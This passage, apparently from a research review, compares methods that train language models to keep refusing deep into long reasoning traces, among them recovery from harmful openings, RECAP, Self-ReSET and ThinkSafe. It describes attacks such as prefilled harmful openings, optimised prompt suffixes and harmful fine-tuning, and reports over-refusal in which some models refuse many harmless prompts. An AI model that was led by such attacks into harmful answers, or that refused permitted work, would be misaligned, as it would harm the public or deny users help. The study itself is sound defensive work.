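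Neither the problem nor the remedy transfers directly to safety fine-tuning, which often lasts only a few epochs. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, whereas Byrd and Lipton's results took over 100 to settle under the more extreme weights. Early stopping also kept weights useful in experiments by Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, even with cross-entropy. A language model usually can't predict every word of an open-ended response with near certainty, so its loss doesn't approach zero as easily as a classifier's. A dataset like DirectRefusal could be an exception, because every reasoning trace in it is the same sentence.

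Wang, Chatterji and colleagues did not test their loss on text. Using it for a language model might also have a drawback, because the coverage results of Chen and colleagues depend on the logarithmic loss it would replace.

Recent experiments suggest that weighting the training data affects how well language models fine-tune, though not always for the better. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) gave more weight to examples that were already easy for the small model Gemma 2 2B. Weighting each token made it hard for the model to learn the new mathematics task, and using one weight per response worked better. In medical question answering, *PriFT* (2026) found that token weights worked better when they came from the original pretrained model than when they came from the model being fine-tuned. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) reports that weighting reduced performance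 until the method accounted for how the optimiser turns gradients into updates.

These methods choose weights to preserve old abilities or pick out useful examples, and do not estimate how much more common a state is in use than in the training data. The experiments show that weighting examples can matter in fine-tuning, but they do not test whether it would extend refusal from short texts to long ones. A direct test would fine-tune on a safety dataset with a small share of long traces and compare refusal deep in the trace with and without reweighting the long traces.

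### How many long examples are enough?

Weights would be most useful to a developer whose dataset already contains a reasonable number of relevant long examples. In a brief training run, weights could keep a large majority of short examples from dominating. Discarding some of the short examples would have a similar effect, and Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples this way still affected their networks after long training, when weights did not. Weights can also correct a test score for the lengths that occur in use, and that correction works however long the network has been trained.

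The number of long examples still limits what the developer can learn. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases in a test set are long, and in deployment the model always decides whether to refuse after long reasoning. Reweighting the test set to match gives each long case a weight of 20 and each short case a weight of zero. If the model passes all 50 long cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% would take about 600 long cases without a failure, and increasing the weights on the original 50 wouldn't help.

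Besides being long, the new training examples have to include the kinds of text that lead to failures, and someone has to decide what the model should do at each point. Recovery examples are one attempt to do this.

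## What happens when models are trained to recover from harmful openings?

A recovery example gives the model a response that has already turned harmful and trains it to refuse from that point. This adds states that ordinary safety data leave out, which reweighting that data can't do. Models trained this way recover well from harmful openings of the lengths they trained on, but less often from longer ones. The published tests mostly stop at a few hundred tokens.

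### Adding the missing states

Qi and colleagues used 256 triplets, each made up of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a jailbroken copy of it wrote the harmful answers. In training, the model sees the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, $h_{\le k}$, and learns to continue with the refusal. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

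Half of the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise, $k$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. Only the refusal counts towards the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. The second term trains the model on harmless instructions $x'$ paired with the answers $y'$ it gave before this training, to preserve its ordinary behaviour and usefulness. With $\alpha = 0.2$, each batch had 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones.

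The texts used to train models to recover from harmful openings are incoherent, because the harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows with no transition. Ordinary training data contain almost nothing like them.

The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer after harmful openings of different lengths.

| Length of opening | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
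| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Training made 10 passes through the 256 triplets, so each opening length from 1 to 100 came up only about 13 times, which was evidently enough.

Recovery training also helped against attacks that don't supply an opening. On the same harmful instructions, the success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for an automated attack that adds optimised text to the prompt. When an attacker tried many sampling settings and kept the most harmful answer, the rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions in harmful answers. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the share of answers preferred to those of an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

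An experiment by Lyu and colleagues suggests that the improvement came from the harmful openings rather than from extra refusal training. They trained two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same 256 requests. Attacks that supplied a 25-token harmful opening succeeded 75.3% of the time against the copy trained on plain refusals and 3.8% of the time against the copy trained on refusals that followed 50 tokens of a harmful answer.

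Further fine-tuning could still remove much of the model's safety after recovery training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained model on 100 harmful examples, attacks succeeded 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original model. They had added recovery examples to an already aligned model because Meta's safety data and training pipeline are not public. They expect including such examples from the start would work better.

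### Openings longer than those in training

Qi and colleagues tested openings of at most 40 tokens, well within the 100 tokens used in training, so their results don't show whether the model would recover from longer openings.

*Any-Depth Alignment* tested recovery training on longer harmful openings. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers, which averaged over 3,500 tokens, and used the beginnings of these answers as openings. After a 500-token opening, a version of Gemma-2-9B-IT with Qi and colleagues' recovery training refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, while the original Gemma refused in at most 1.3%. Recovery training therefore still had a large effect at five times its maximum trained length, but the model failed to refuse about half the time. The paper reports that refusal rates decline steadily as openings get longer, with an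 overall rate of about 40% at 500 tokens for models trained this way. This is lower than Gemma's rate, presumably because the researchers also tested a version of Llama-2-7B that did worse.

These refusal rates may be somewhat too low because the researchers looked for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, which would miss refusals that came later or were worded differently. The improvement did not come from a general tendency to refuse more, since the retrained Gemma refused 12.8% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 14.0% for the original.

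Lyu and colleagues found a similar decline over shorter distances when they trained models to recover after exactly 50 tokens of harmful text. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate was 3.8% after 25 tokens, 9.0% after 50, 13.2% after 75 and 20.9% after 100. The rate was already rising between 25 and 50 tokens, so going beyond the trained length may explain only part of the increase. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate rose more sharply beyond that length, from 4.2% after 50 tokens to 20.6% after 75.

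*Any-Depth Alignment* found that the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn can also trigger a refusal deep in a response. The researchers inserted these tokens about every 100 tokens and let the model write up to 20 more tokens each time. If the new text contained a refusal, the response ended. Most well-aligned models refused over 95% of the time at every depth tested, without any retraining. This probably works because the inserted tokens make the model's state deep in a response more like its state at the start, where ordinary safety training applies.

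The method worked less well on a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But a simple classifier using the model's internal activity at the inserted tokens still detected nearly all the harmful responses, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. This suggests that, deep in this kind of text, the model has more trouble acting on signs of harm than detecting them.

### Harmful text later in a response

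Qi and colleagues' recovery examples always put the harmful text first, but a response can also begin safely and turn harmful later. When Lyu and colleagues placed 25 tokens of harmful text partway through a refusal, the model trained on harmful openings failed 18.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% when the same text came first.

To correct this, they borrowed an idea from adversarial training, in which a model practises on the hardest cases that a search can find. For each triplet, the procedure picks 32 random points in the refusal. It cuts the refusal at each point and adds the first 50 tokens of the harmful answer, which gives 32 candidate states. It then gives each state $s$ the score

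$$\Phi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(h_{\text{next}} \mid s) \;-\; \max_{c}\, \frac{1}{|c|}\log \pi_\theta(c \mid s).$$

The first term is the average log-probability per token of the next $T$ tokens of the harmful answer. The second is the same average for a stock refusal opening $c$, whichever of four the model is most likely to produce. A high score means that the model gives the harmful continuation a much higher probability per token than the refusal. The model then trains on the highest-scoring state, with the original refusal as the target. Because the model changes during training, the search runs again at every step.

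A developer who uses importance weighting has to know how common each state is in use, but one who trains on the worst case does not. If the highest loss over a set of states is at most $\epsilon$, the average loss over that set is also at most $\epsilon$, however often each state occurs. Lyu and colleagues' procedure only approximates worst-case training, since it samples the positions and ranks them by $\Phi$ instead of by the loss. It also offers no guarantee for states outside the set, and all of its candidate positions lie within the length of an ordinary refusal plus 50 tokens.

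The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after each kind of training.

| Training | 25 tokens, mid-refusal | 100 tokens, mid-refusal | 25 tokens, at the start | 100 tokens, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from worst positions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training on the worst positions nearly eliminated failures in the middle of a refusal and did almost as well at the start, even though its examples always placed harmful text after at least part of a refusal. Two other models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT, also improved in the middle of a refusal. With 100 tokens of harmful text at the start, Llama did better with this training than with training on openings (23.1% against 29.0%), but Gemma did worse (29.2% against 22.6%).

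Lyu and colleagues did not compare their search with training on randomly chosen positions, so it is unclear how much the search itself contributed. Moving the harmful text around might have produced much of the improvement on its own. They also did not measure over-refusal, and they counted a response as safe if a stock refusal phrase appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens, even if the model then helped.

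### Reasoning models that start from flawed reasoning

A reasoning model faces the corresponding problem when its reasoning trace begins badly. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models continue from the first 200 words of reasoning by a small, poorly aligned model. The rate of safe answers fell from 72% to 35% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and from 95% to 77% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which comes from a different family.

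Their remedy, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning. The training set has 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the harmful and harmless prompts, the reasoning trace starts with 500 words written by another model. On harmful prompts, these words treat the request as an ordinary task. On harmless prompts, they argue for refusing. The model being trained writes the rest of the trace and the answer. Its reward depends only on the answer, so it has to overcome the flawed reasoning to score well. The inserted words do not count towards the training objective.

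The flawed openings also restore some of the training signal that a model loses once it reliably refuses. The method samples 16 responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Suppose that the reward is simply pass or fail and that the model refuses a harmful request 99.9% of the time. The 16 responses then differ in only about 1.6% of cases, and when they all pass, there is nothing to learn from. If a flawed opening raises the failure rate to 20%, they differ about 97% of the time. (Peng and colleagues' main experiments used a graded safety score, but RECAP also worked with a pass-or-fail one.)

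The table compares RECAP with plain reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The models are R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

| | 8B before | 8B plain | 8B RECAP | 14B before | 14B plain | 14B RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% | 68.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| The same after flawed reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
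| Safe answers, WildJailbreak | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% | 34.4% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Helpful answers, harmless prompts that look harmful | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Correct answers, MATH500 | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

Plain reinforcement learning was enough for direct requests. RECAP helped mainly with flawed reasoning, where it cut failures from about 20% to under 2%, and with disguised requests, where the test supplied no reasoning. For the 8B model, it also avoided the over-refusal that plain training caused. The improvement does not seem to depend on the automatic grader. Human raters who judged 250 responses found 92.8% of RECAP's safe, compared with 82.0% for plain training.

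Every inserted opening in RECAP's training is wrong, so a model could also score well by recognising inserted text and doing the opposite. The results on disguised requests are evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, since there was no inserted text to reverse. Researchers could test this further by starting the trained models from sound reasoning and checking whether they still follow it.

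Peng and colleagues also varied the flawed openings in smaller experiments that used the 8B model and left out the mathematics problems. The model was less safe when every harmful prompt came with a flawed opening than when only some did. The researchers conclude that it had not learned to start reasoning safely on its own. Openings taken from safe reasoning gave worse results than no openings, presumably because the model could earn its reward just by continuing them. The model therefore needs practice correcting mistakes, not just longer training texts.

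### How deep does RECAP reach?

The 500 words of flawed reasoning come to roughly 650 tokens, several times the longest opening that Qi and colleagues used. Safety generally improved as Peng and colleagues lengthened the openings from 100 to 500 words. At 700 words, safety and helpfulness declined, although the model was still safer than with plain training. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to rely too much on the supplied text. If so, extending the openings to thousands of tokens could make the results worse.

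The flawed openings in the main test were apparently the same 200-word extracts as in the first experiment, so the test did not go beyond the trained length. In one of two harder tests, the researchers replaced the entire trace with flawed reasoning, and the model had to answer without a chance to correct it. The 8B model trained with RECAP still answered safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after plain training.

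The other test came closer to measuring greater depth. After the model had recovered and answered, the researchers restarted it from the flawed reasoning, with all the earlier text still in its context. The share of safe answers fell from 98.7% in the first round to 97.4% in the third, a difference of four prompts out of 313. Under plain training, the share fell from 79.2% to 69.7%. By the third round, the context held three flawed openings and two complete attempts by the model, so it was probably longer than the openings in training. However, it also contained the model's two earlier refusals, which may have made a third more likely.

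The timing of the corrections suggests that RECAP's models do more than react to the end of the inserted text. Peng and colleagues looked at where a model first questioned its own reasoning after a flawed opening. This happened after the first quarter of the model's own text in 69% of cases, and in the last quarter in 12%. On disguised requests with no inserted text, RECAP's models questioned their reasoning in 74% of cases, compared with 44% after plain training. Such remarks don't always affect the outcome. Ri and colleagues found that most visible changes of direction left the answer unchanged.

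The flawed openings in these experiments all came from other models. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, openings from a Llama model worked about as well as those from a Qwen model, so the exact source may not matter much. Training on a model's own unsafe traces is a separate method, which could cover mistakes that other models don't make.

### How much data is needed?

These experiments use few harmful prompts. Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues each use 256, and RECAP uses 1,000. RECAP needs more computation than you might expect, because its model writes 16 responses to each prompt, or 32,000 responses in a single pass through its 2,000 harmful and harmless prompts.

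*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* tests whether ordinary safety fine-tuning can use less data if the examples are carefully selected. The researchers ran their refusal probe on 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set and measured how far the refusal score fell from its peak during the reasoning to the end of the trace. They then fine-tuned two R1-distilled models on the 700 examples with the largest drops.

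| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B / 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B / 7B | MMLU-Pro accuracy, 8B / 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| Chosen by a safety classifier | 5,600 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
| Chosen by the drop in refusal score | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

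The middle two columns give attack success rates. The 700 examples are 1.75% of the full set, which agrees with the 1.7% in the paper's abstract. The introduction gives 1.3%, which would be 520 examples and doesn't fit the reported results. Training on the smaller set achieved most of the full set's safety improvement, but left attack success rates two to six times as high. The paper calls the safety of the two comparable. Models trained on the smaller set lost less accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

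The results don't show that the refusal probe was responsible, because the table has no comparison with 700 examples chosen at random. STAR-1 made reasoning models much safer with 1,000 examples chosen for quality and variety, so 700 random examples might also have worked fairly well. The method also selects prompts rather than states, so a prompt on which the model changes course at the end of a long trace adds a deep state to the training data only if the training response also contains a long trace.

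## Is it better to train on states the model reaches itself?

Most recovery examples start from harmful text written by another model, but a deployed reasoning model has to recover from its own mistakes. Researchers in imitation learning faced this problem long before language models, because a learner that copies an expert trains on situations the expert reached and then has to act in situations it reaches itself.

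### How small mistakes compound

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, in which the learner is trained on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action in each state. Supervised fine-tuning on written refusals works this way. A program trained to clone a good driver will have few recordings of a car halfway off the road, because good drivers rarely end up there. If the program drifts slightly, it enters states that are less common in its training data, where it is likely to drift further.

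Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each state on the expert's path, the task has $T$ steps, and each bad step costs 1. In the worst case, one mistake leaves the learner lost for the rest of the task. As Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, the first mistake then comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $T-t+1$, so the expected cost is

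$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \le \min\{T,\ T^2\epsilon\}.$$

Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the total loss. Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the loss grows this fast. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves that example perfectly after a single demonstration. The example shows how much harm a given error rate can do, but not whether a learner with enough data would have that error rate.

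### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, and the expert marks what it would have done in each state the learner reached. These corrections join all the earlier data, the learner trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. In the notation of *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the policy that collects the data in round $i$ is

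$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i,$$

so the expert $\pi^*$ chooses the action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner $\hat\pi_i$ chooses it otherwise. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

How much DAgger helps depends on whether the expert can recover from the model's mistakes. Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter $\mu$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert acts from then on. If $\mu$ is small, DAgger's error bound grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. For a refusal, $\mu$ is close to 0 while the model has only written "Sure, here is how", since an expert could still continue with a harmless response. It is 1 if the next token completes a dangerous instruction that no later refusal can take back.

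Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for any learner, even one that can consult the expert during practice, there is a problem on which the error grows quadratically with $T$. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible states and $N$ rounds of practice, the expected performance gap between the learner and the expert is at least about $|\mathcal{S}|T^2/N$. The learner doesn't know the right action in states it never visited, and the proof constructs a problem where mistakes in those states have lasting effects. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so DAgger can't improve on it in the worst case.

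This result treats every state as unrelated to every other, which is much too pessimistic for a language model. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know which state an action will lead to. A model that is writing a reasoning trace does know, because the next state is just the current text plus the chosen token. Rajaraman and colleagues show that a learner with this knowledge can bring the growth down to $T^{3/2}$. (An agent that waits for a tool or a user to reply lacks it.)

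### A harmful answer counts once

Suppose a response has $T = 1{,}000$ tokens and the model departs from a safe expert with probability $\epsilon = 0.0001$ at each one. The quadratic formula gives $T^2\epsilon = 100$ bad tokens out of a possible 1,000. If we instead count harmful answers, each response adds at most 1 to the total. An answer can be harmful only if the model departs from the expert at some token, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most the sum of the per-token probabilities, $T\epsilon = 0.1$. Since 100 out of 1,000 is also 10%, the first figure looks alarming mostly because it counts tokens rather than responses.

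A limit of $T\epsilon$ still grows with length and would reach 1 at 10,000 tokens, which guarantees nothing. Foster and colleagues remove this growth too, by showing that $\epsilon$ shrinks as demonstrations get longer if the learner minimises the log loss, the usual loss for language models.

In the simplest case, the expert always does the same thing in a given state, and the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's. If a policy departs from the expert somewhere in a share $\delta$ of responses, the probability that it matches all of $n$ demonstrations is $(1-\delta)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\delta n}$. Once $n$ is well above $\ln|\Pi|/\delta$, probably no such policy matches every demonstration. Response length doesn't appear in this calculation because one departure anywhere in a demonstration rules a policy out.

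This limits the expected cost to about $R\ln|\Pi|/n$, where $R$ is the highest possible cost of one response. With $R = 1$, $\ln|\Pi| = 100$ and 10,000 demonstrations, the limit is about 0.01 at any response length. The older analysis multiplies this by the length $T$, which gives 10 for a 1,000-token response and is uninformative because the cost can't exceed 1. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse, as the theory predicts. Length also mattered little in simplified tests on language generation, though those results were less clear-cut.

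By this analysis, a developer with enough good demonstrations has little reason to use DAgger for refusals. Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert can't improve on log-loss cloning without further assumptions about the policies, although they suggest it may help in practice for reasons the theory leaves out, such as exploration. Their analysis also assumes that $\ln|\Pi|$ doesn't grow with length. If the learner had a separate rule for each position, the error bound would again include the factor $T$. A transformer helps by using the same weights at every position, but those weights can still represent rules that depend on position, such as the "saferous" one.

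The proof assumes full-length demonstrations, though, and that premise fails for reasoning models. Developers often produce long reasoning through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, while the safety demonstrations are separate and short. A model that receives a harmful request presented as a technical problem may start solving it in a style that no safety demonstration contains. It is then off the expert's path from the start, rather than drifting off it through a series of small errors. An $\epsilon$ of 0.0001 measured on safety examples puts no limit on its behaviour there, so the figure of 0.1 doesn't apply. For reasoning models, the better argument for training on the model's own states is therefore that it covers states the demonstrations miss, and compounding errors matter less.

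### Recovering from the model's own unsafe reasoning

The method closest to this idea comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*. They argue that fixed recovery data cover only a narrow part of the mistakes a model can make, and that the model's mistakes change as it trains. Self-ReSET therefore collects them during training:

1. The model answers a prompt, and a separate monitor labels every token of the reasoning trace as safe or unsafe.
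2. If two tokens in a row are unsafe, the software cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores the prompt with the text up to that point. The store holds 256 such openings and discards the oldest first.
3. Later training steps start from stored openings if there are any, and from ordinary prompts otherwise. The model writes 16 continuations from each starting point.
4. A continuation earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe and, on a harmless prompt, isn't a refusal. If all 16 earn the same reward, the training algorithm drops them.

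Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't need an expert to write corrections. The model has to learn to recover on its own, and the reward depends only on whether it succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning algorithm on the same prompts without stored openings. They also reproduced RECAP, the method with fixed flawed openings, with openings written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the share of safe answers to disguised requests from WildJailbreak, then to expert-written prompts about national security and public safety.

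| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% / 49.6% | 48.8% / 48.0% | 56.0% / 48.9% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 70.5% / 66.4% | 87.8% / 74.2% | 82.8% / 62.7% |
| RECAP (reproduced) | 74.9% / 69.5% | 93.0% / 81.5% | 80.2% / 62.5% |
| Self-ReSET | 91.3% / 82.4% | 94.6% / 87.7% | 95.1% / 77.2% |

Self-ReSET did best in every column, and not by refusing more. The trained models answered 96% to 98% of harmless prompts that look harmful, and their mathematics scores stayed about the same as before training.

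For the model in the first column, the openings in the RECAP comparison came from that same model before training. Self-ReSET still led by 16 points on WildJailbreak, so its advantage there can't come just from using the model's own text instead of another model's. Self-ReSET also updated its openings as the model changed, and ended each one where the reasoning first turned unsafe. Zhang and colleagues did not test these features separately. Running Self-ReSET with openings from another model, cut in the same way, would show how much it matters which model wrote them.

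They did test recovery at different depths, by having each model continue from a prefix of 50 to 750 tokens of unsafe reasoning or from a complete unsafe trace. The table gives the share of safe answers.

| Model and training | 50 tokens | 250 tokens | 750 tokens | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RECAP | 38.9% | 21.4% | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Self-ReSET | 74.8% | 55.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
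| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, RECAP | 72.4% | 56.9% | 43.1% | 40.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Self-ReSET | 82.1% | 76.4% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, RECAP | 60.4% | 45.3% | 39.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET | 87.7% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 81.1% |

Zhang and colleagues describe Self-ReSET's recovery as stable across depths, which is fair for Qwen3-8B but not for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose success rate fell 30 percentage points between 50 and 750 tokens. In all three models, Self-ReSET still kept a larger share of its initial success rate than RECAP did.

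This test favours Self-ReSET because it uses the kind of state that Self-ReSET trains on. A fairer test used reasoning collected from DeepSeek-R1 in another attack, where the harmful aim is hidden among harmless steps. The two R1-distilled models trained with Self-ReSET answered safely 23.5% and 37% of the time, compared with 2% and 10.5% for RECAP. So the training carried over to another model's reasoning, although the models still failed in most cases.

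On this evidence, training on the model's own current mistakes worked better than training on fixed openings. The comparison is reasonably well controlled, since the prompts, reward and training algorithm were the same. But it comes from a single group, who reproduced the competing method, RECAP, themselves because its code was not public. Peng and colleagues' original version of RECAP also included mathematics problems in the training, and it improved more over plain reinforcement learning on Llama-8B than the reproduction did.

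The monitor also limits which mistakes the model trains on. In a check on 2,935 partial traces, 94% of those it flagged were unsafe, but it missed 904 unsafe ones, about a third of the total. If the missed mistakes have something in common, such as harm that builds up gradually, Self-ReSET will rarely train on mistakes of that kind.

### Safety examples in the model's own words

Having the model write its own safety examples once, before training, takes less compute. *ThinkSafe* puts an instruction in front of each harmful prompt, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. A frozen copy of the model writes the reasoning and the refusal, and a safety classifier discards unsafe results. The model then trains on the rest with the instruction removed. For harmless prompts, the copy answers without an added instruction.

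The reason for using the model's own text is to change it as little as possible. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over responses to a prompt, let $\alpha$ be the probability that a response passes the safety classifier, and let $p^+$ be the distribution of the model's own passing responses. For any distribution $r$ that contains only passing responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p) = -\ln\alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^+).$$

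This follows because $p^+$ equals $p/\alpha$ on every response that passes. The second term is zero only when $r = p^+$, so the model's own safe responses are the closest safe target. The first term is unavoidable, and is 0.05 nats if the model is safe 95% of the time and 3 nats if it is safe 5% of the time. The instruction to refuse changes which safe responses appear, so ThinkSafe only approximates this target on harmful prompts.

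Its examples are indeed more predictable for the model. Qwen3-1.7B assigns a typical token in them a probability of about 65%, compared with 14% for a token in STAR-1. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, then for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. HarmBench is another set of harmful requests. The last column averages four tests of mathematics and science.

| Training data | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
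|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% / 52.3% | 38.4% / 49.7% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 76.1% / 67.7% |
| SafeChain | 41.2% / 44.5% | 36.4% / 42.5% | 1.2% / 1.6% | 78.7% / 64.1% |
| STAR-1 | 24.4% / 21.3% | 29.3% / 17.6% | 6.8% / 12.0% | 78.6% / 64.5% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.1% / 27.1% | 7.4% / 21.2% | 1.2% / 1.6% | 78.4% / 67.6% |

SafeChain is the closest comparison because it uses the same prompts, but its teacher was not instructed to refuse. That instruction turns out to be essential. When the researchers left it out and kept a prompt only if five sampled answers were all safe, Qwen3-8B ended up no safer than before. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time passes that filter only 3% of the time, so the filter keeps mostly prompts the model already handles well.

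Another experiment separated the effect of the instruction from the effect of who wrote the text. Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, each trained on data that the other had written under the instruction. Both got worse at reasoning, with Qwen3-1.7B losing 22.6 percentage points. Safety did not suffer in the same way. The R1 model's combined failure score, which is the average of three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate, fell by 14.3 points when it trained on Qwen's data and by 8 points when it trained on its own. Training on a model's own text therefore protected its reasoning but wasn't necessary for safety.

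*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* supports the first half of this. Its method, DGR, asks the model to put the traces and answers of an existing safety dataset into its own words, and keeps the original wherever the rewriting runs too long or turns into commentary. The researchers applied it to s1.1-7B, whose average reasoning accuracy was 57.8% before safety training. (R1-ACT is a dataset whose traces follow a fixed structure, including an explicit judgment of whether the request is harmful.)

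| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe answers, original data | Safe answers, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost reasoning accuracy for the first two datasets but little for STAR-1. The first two repeat the same phrases in every example, whereas STAR-1's traces already vary. The benefit may therefore come largely from breaking up the repetition, and less from matching the model's own distribution. Rewriting DirectRefusal also lowered the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak from 98.8% to 91.2%.

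The same paper tested how few examples are enough to make a model refuse. After fine-tuning on just ten STAR-1 examples that had not been rewritten, s1.1-7B answered safely 98.2% of the time, up from 38.3%. Ten examples from either of the other datasets brought it to 88% or 89%. The researchers conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. That is plausible, because ten examples can't teach much about what is harmful. But the models also started refusing 48% to 70% of harmless prompts that look harmful, so the examples activated something closer to a habit of refusing than to good judgment.

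Neither method trains on states that the model reaches through its own mistakes. ThinkSafe's traces come from a model prompted to refuse from the start, and DGR's come from a model paraphrasing a refusal. Both give the model more familiar text to learn from, but neither trains it to recognize, 3,000 tokens into a trace, that a task has become harmful.

### Corrections at every token

On-policy distillation is closer to DAgger. The current model, or student, writes a response, and at every token a teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given in the same state. The student then moves towards them. The teacher can be a copy of the student with extra information. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), the student sees a prompt $\tilde x$ with distracting additions, the teacher sees the clean prompt $x$, and training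 reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x)}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) isolates the effect of training a student model on states it reaches itself rather than on its teacher's. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had safety built into its pretraining, while the student, SmolLM2-1.7B, did not. The student became more robust when it learned from the teacher's corrections to the student's own text than when it learned from text the teacher had written. Learning from the teacher's text could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety fine-tuning did.

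It is less certain whether the text has to come from the current model or can come from an earlier copy. *ThinkSafe* compared the two on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

| Training | Combined failure score | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a penalty for changing harmless answers | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |
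| Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
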